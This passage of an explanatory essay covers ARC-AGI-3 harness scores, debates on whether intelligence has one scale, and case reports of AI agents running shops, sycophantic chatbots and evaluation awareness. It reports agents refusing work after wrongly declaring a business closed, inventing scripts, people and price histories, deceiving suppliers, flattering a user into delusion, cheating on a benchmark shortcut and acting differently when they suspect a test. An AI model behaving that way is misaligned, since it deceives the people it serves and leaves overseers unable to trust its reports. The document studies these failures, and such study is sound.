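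The other is to keep most of the games secret. The foundation suspects that models had trained on many puzzles like those in its earlier tests. While solving one of these puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the tests' number code for colours, in which 3 means green, although its prompt hadn't mentioned the code. The foundation therefore made the secret games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones.

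### Two scores for one model

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another. The gap between those two September scores comes from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves.

ARC Prize's Standard harness works the same way for every company's models. It lets the model carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize tested Astra with different amounts of reasoning before each move:

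| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. It also notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without mentioning that Sol had used the Standard harness.

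The headline goes too far, however. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra still scored 62.7%. Sol reached only 38.3% when OpenAI gave it retained reasoning and a condensed history, even though this was on the easier public games. Astra must therefore be much better at these games than Sol.

The Standard harness score is better for comparing models from different companies, but the Provider Adapter score seems more reasonable for comparing a model with people, because the human testers could also remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

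The foundation originally planned to use no harness for its official scores, partly because some harnesses contain strategies for particular games. With one such harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The Provider Adapter contains no such strategies, and ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It also invented a compact notation for each game, with notes such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" to record planned changes to two coloured mechanisms. In a separate set-up that allowed code, it wrote programs to model the moving guards in a maze and another to check its predictions against what happened.

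This is some of the best evidence that a system can work out the rules of a small, unfamiliar world without a human judge. But Astra needed feedback from the game to correct its mistakes, and it had already learned a great deal from human data. ARC Prize notes that the games, unlike much of the real world, are deterministic and have fixed goals. It doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI.

The official competition uses another set of hidden games and gives systems nine hours without internet access. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists a score of 16.53 under those rules. The conditions are too different for a direct comparison with Astra.

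### Better at what?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that there is no single scale of intelligence. If they are right, a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 cannot place Astra at or above the human level on such a scale. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but think that any way of combining a system's abilities into one number would be arbitrary. If one reasonable set of weights gives a system a score of 3.56, another equally reasonable set will give it a very different score. Leike and Hutter's theorem is an extreme mathematical case of the same problem.

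Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human-like patterns of ability "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to be "strange intelligence". A strange system might have an insight that no person would have, then make a mistake that hardly anyone would. For example, an image classifier can mislabel a photograph after researchers make changes that people don't notice. Some experiments suggest that the classifier responds consistently to real patterns in the image that people can't see. People also fall for optical illusions, which we don't take as proof that they lack intelligence.

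They conclude that neither one bizarre failure nor success at one kind of task is enough to show whether a system has general intelligence. By this reasoning, Astra's 99.9% is strong evidence that it can play unfamiliar grid games, but much weaker evidence that it can run a kitchen.

A deeper disagreement is whether a single scale could exist even in principle. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) distinguish two views. Realists think intelligence is one universal capacity that systems have to different degrees. Oldenburg and colleagues place the Legg-Hutter measure and the ARC tests on this side. Pluralists think there are many kinds of intelligence, each tied to a particular sort of agent and environment, and that no common scale can rank them.

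One of their examples is the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless sand by keeping track of distance and direction. This method would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A realist can say that ants and people solve the same problem, finding a path, in different ways. A pluralist replies that only an outside observer sees it as the same problem.

Oldenburg and colleagues point out that if every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, as pluralism holds, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word means very little. Realism is hard to apply because, even if a universal capacity exists, there is no agreed way to weight the tests meant to measure it.

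You can judge whether the kitchen robot has improved without settling this. If its new world model predicts rolls, bottles and gloves better than the old one did, the robot has improved at predicting those things, however you weight them. If the model predicts rolls better but bottles worse, the answer depends on which matters more. And if it predicts squeezes better but the robot is worse at fetching food, a claim that the robot has improved is misleading unless it names the task.

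People chose the measure in all the tests below, but they didn't always keep control of the result:

| Test | What corrects the system | Who chose the measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turing-style test | A human judge's verdict | Turing, and the researchers who choose the judges and the time limit |
| Chess or Go | The result of the game | The people who made the rules |
| Legg-Hutter measure | Rewards in every computable environment | Legg and Hutter, and whoever chooses the reference language |
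| Forecasting tournament | Events, as the written rules count them | The people who write the questions and choose the scoring rule |
| ARC-AGI-3 | The hidden rules of each game | The ARC Prize Foundation, using human testers to set the standard |

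## What deployed systems show when their picture of the world drifts

Most of those tests last minutes or hours. A deployed system may run for weeks, and a mistake it makes one day can go into the notes it reads the next. Since 2025, companies have published accounts of AI agents that ran small businesses in this way. An agent here is a language model that a program calls repeatedly, so it can send an email or change a price, see the result and decide what to do next.

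### A shopkeeper in a blue blazer

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the experiment. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers in the office chat, while people from Andon Labs filled the fridge. Claudius kept notes because its full history was too long for it to read at once.

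On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation with Sarah from Andon Labs about restocking, but nobody named Sarah worked there. When an employee said so, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. During the night it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After staff pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

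Then Claudius noticed that it was 1 April. Its notes recorded a meeting at which security told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. Neither the meeting nor the joke had happened, but Claudius repeated this explanation to the staff, stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop.

People corrected Claudius twice without success, and it finally recovered through another false story. If we judged it only by whether its picture of the world had improved since the day before, it would pass, even though the reason for the improvement was made up. Anthropic doesn't know why the episode began or how it ended. The set-up was also partly deceptive, because Andon Labs was secretly playing the wholesaler and Claudius's instructions said it was using email when it was using the chat program Slack. We can't tell from one episode in one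 month how often such things happen.

Other corrections didn't last. An employee asked why Claudius gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

### Saying it and believing it

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 customers. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives several more examples of agents inventing things. One agent, which used GPT-5, claimed to have a script that filled an Amazon basket. When someone from Andon Labs questioned it, the agent gave the script's name and a list of inputs. When the person threatened to shut it down, the agent offered to stop using the script but never admitted that there wasn't one.

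Another agent, running on gpt-oss-20b, said that a team of four set its prices. When asked for their names, it gave four, although it had just acknowledged in its written reasoning that it had no actual names to give. Its picture of the company may have been accurate, and only its answer false. An untrue statement is therefore not enough to show that an agent's world model has drifted.

In another case from the report, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 announced a happy hour in which everything cost $1, and accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. After someone asked whether this was financially viable, the agent compared about $493,000 in costs with $40 in revenue, asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders. The question seems to have worked because it made the agent check its accounts. Andon Labs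 says such reminders generally help, but it didn't compare agents that received them with agents that didn't.

### A manager with the same blind spots

Anthropic's December 2025 follow-up, also titled *Project Vend*, covers a more successful phase. Claudius now used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and the weeks in which it lost money largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to look up both the price and the delivery time before quoting either. It could also always see what it had paid for each item, and neither check required it to agree with anyone.

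Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash, but this helped much less. Cash refused more than a hundred requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. Some mornings, staff found that the two agents had been chatting all night and had moved on to "eternal transcendence". Andon Labs had also noticed agents' language becoming grander as they talked to one another in its own machines.

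Anthropic points out that Claudius and Cash shared many blind spots because they were the same underlying model. When a product engineer proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for January, neither agent recognized that a 1958 American law bans such contracts, and another employee had to tell them. The agents did check each other, but like a model trained on its own output, they mostly received information they already had.

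People could mislead Claudius as well as correct it. While staff were choosing a name for the new manager, one claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular suggestion. Claudius believed this and announced that the colleague who had made the suggestion was now the real chief executive, and the project's overseers had to step in. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* later tested a similar set-up, and according to Futurism, the agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, which ruined it financially.

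Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the second phase, while its staff gradually tired of demanding discounts, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the better results.

### The order that hadn't arrived

A simulation makes it easier to compare agents, because it gives them all the same shop and leaves out the pranksters. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent emailed suppliers, whose replies came from another language model, and sent a helper program to fill the machine. Sales depended on prices, the weather and the day of the week. The score was the agent's cash plus the value of its unsold stock. These are some of the results, from five runs of each model:

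| | Average score | Worst run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person, one run | $844 | $844 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

The worst runs usually started with the same small mistake about deliveries. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and on that morning the agent assumed the goods had arrived, though they might not come until later in the day. It told the helper to put them in the machine, and the helper reported an error. To recover, the agent only had to wait and check again.

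In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the error as a complete system failure and declared the business closed. The simulation kept charging $2 a day. Sonnet reported the charges to the FBI as theft and refused to do any more work, on the grounds that the business no longer existed. The only replies it received were automatic reminders to continue its mission.

Each $2 charge in this run was good evidence that the business was still open, but Sonnet interpreted it as evidence of a crime. It resembled the dogmatist with the coin, whose belief no number of heads could change. To be calibrated against the world, a system needs observations, but it also has to consider that its own account of them might be wrong.

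Claude 3.5 Haiku had the opposite problem. It checked its inventory only once, before an order arrived, and then accused the supplier of keeping its money. Its emails grew more threatening until it gave the supplier one second to pay.

A few agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed and did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. Then it began writing a story about an agent in its position. While writing it, the model checked its inbox again and found that the delivery email, which it had already seen, was dated after its attempt to fill the machine. It tried again and sold some of the goods, all without human help.

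Backlund and Petersson found little sign that the agents broke down when they began to forget, even though they could read only the most recent part of their history. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full. Removing the daily fee didn't help GPT-4o mini. It tended to wait for the next day, like the robot that has nothing to gain by leaving its dark room.

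### Better scores and other mistakes

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a full simulated year. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, customers may demand refunds, and only the bank balance at the end counts. In September 2026 the averages over five or six runs, rounded to the nearest $100, included these:

| Model | Balance after a year |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
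| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,000 |

The best balance had been rising by about $822 a month. The leading models used their tools at a steady rate all year, while the early ones did less and less. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times Astra's balance.

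Drift in a newer model can look more like a failure to change course. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, a post from Andon Labs, describes a model that priced its Coke well above its competitors' and wouldn't lower the price even when sales stopped. Its reasoning mentioned "premium positioning". It rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run, and it made less money at the maximum reasoning setting than at a lower one. This is a problem for the view that a system can be judged by its own improvement, because the model kept working on its picture of the business without correcting the part that the lack of sales had shown to be wrong.

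An agent can also earn a good balance dishonestly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. An agent that invents a price history to get a discount may still have an accurate picture of its business. *Vending-Bench 2* scores only the money, so its results can't distinguish deceptive success from honest success. *AutoVend* (2026) makes the related point that final results alone explain little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

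### When the user agrees

A chatbot that loses touch with the world may please its user, whereas the vending agents usually annoyed somebody when they did. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version praised bad ideas and encouraged people's doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the rewards that kept flattery in check. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in the trial liked it, and the company released it.

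That was very direct calibration against people, and it made the model worse. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer, which is a poor guide to whether the answer is true.

The best-documented individual case is probably that of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, which Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported in the *New York Times* in August 2025. Brooks spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT about a mathematical theory. The theory was worthless, but ChatGPT called it a breakthrough with dangerous consequences for computer security. He asked more than 50 times whether it was real, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. He stopped believing in the theory when he described the situation to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which put the chance that the theory was right close to zero.

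Brooks sensibly asked ChatGPT for a second opinion. But its answers depended on what he believed, and by then his beliefs depended on its answers, so its agreement couldn't confirm that he was right. Gemini was useful because it hadn't been part of the conversation.

For the dispute about AGI, this means agreement with people is a check only if their judgements are at least partly independent of the system's. A chatbot and one user can share a vocabulary and a set of beliefs, and constantly correct each other within them, while both lose touch with external reality. They have also lost touch with consensus reality, since any mathematician could have told them they were wrong.

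Experiments suggest that the problem isn't limited to one company. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues tested eight language models on 16 scripted conversations in which a simulated user became increasingly deluded. They scored each reply from 0, if it challenged the delusion, to 2, if it confirmed it. The average score was 0.91. The models can be compared because they all got the same scripts, but the experiment couldn't measure what a real person would have believed afterwards.

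In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 560,000 people. The figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT confirmed or caused a delusion, and some of these people would have been ill anyway.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues, in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), came closer to measuring the conversations themselves by using an AI model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They found a severe potential for distorting the user's picture of reality in about one in 1,300. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still tended to rate the conversations favourably. If that is right, a company that relied on ratings would be especially likely to miss the failures that had convinced the user.

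### Not knowing which world it is

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had acted on real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Those actions alone don't show how the models represented their surroundings.

A model can also correctly believe it is in a test and still do badly. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays Andon Labs' findings from running Claude Fable 5.2 on *Vending-Bench 2*. The model recognised the benchmark and recalled from the original paper that each product had a reference price and a base level of sales. It suspected a set-up when a supplier went out of business, and treated a customer's complaint as a test question. It bargained weakly, placed only small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and came 12th.

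Fable 5.2 was right that it was in a simulation, and also right about the suppliers, since the benchmark's designers do make some of them fail. But a bankrupt simulated supplier still delivers nothing, so the sensible response is to find another one, as it would be in a real shop. The model's suspicion may have distracted it from doing this, though a news summary of its ranking can't prove that the suspicion cost it money.

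A model's picture of its situation can also affect how honestly it behaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested this with a task that offers an illegitimate shortcut. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but reduced that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as very tentative. The added line might also act as a hint to behave well, without changing the model's picture of its situation.

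cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses figures from Anthropic on a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model's internal activity seemed to show it treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. The audit is a test, so the model was right each time. To find out whether it can tell tests from real work, we would also need to know how often it makes the same judgement when the work is real. If that happened 43% of the time too, its suspicions would carry no information. cheema's own complaint is that Anthropic has published little about how these suspicions alter the model's behaviour.

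Anthropic's guidance, which cheema quotes, is that Claude should behave consistently whether a situation is real or simulated, and bear in mind that the consequences may be real. That seems sensible for a system that can't be sure, because treating a real organisation as simulated could do serious harm, while the opposite mistake would do little.

### Three kinds of missing correction

The systems in these cases lacked different things, so the same remedy wouldn't have helped them all:

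| Case | What was missing | What could have supplied it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent believes that its order has arrived | An up-to-date observation of the world, and a willingness to learn from it | Checking the inventory again that afternoon |
| A chatbot and its user develop a false theory | Someone outside the conversation | A mathematician, or a system that hasn't seen the earlier messages |
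| A system can't tell a test from real work | Knowledge of which world its actions affect | Reliable information about the set-up from whoever built it |

More conversation with his chatbot wouldn't have helped Brooks. Checking the inventory wouldn't tell a vending agent whether the whole shop was simulated, because a good simulation gives consistent readings. People have that information, but the agent may be unable to get it by observing, just as the system with the telescope couldn't learn of the astronomers' vote on Pluto that way. Unlike the vote, which set a convention, whether the shop is simulated is a fact about the agent's surroundings.

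This evidence comes largely from case reports, which are better at showing that something can happen than how often it does. Companies and journalists select the strangest episodes, and a month in which an agent ran a shop without incident wouldn't have made the news. Much of the evidence also comes from firms that build the models or sell services for testing them. These firms have the fullest records, but they also decide which ones to publish.

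Most of the cases have no comparison group. *Vending-Bench* compared its models with one person who played once, for five hours, and Project Vend had no human shopkeeper facing the same customers. To find out whether people keep an agent's picture of the world accurate, someone could set up 100 identical shops run by agents, have staff answer the agent's questions in half of them, and count the false beliefs in each group after a month. A third group could replace the staff with an hourly automatic inventory check, which would show how much of the benefit came from the people and how much from the facts they passed on.
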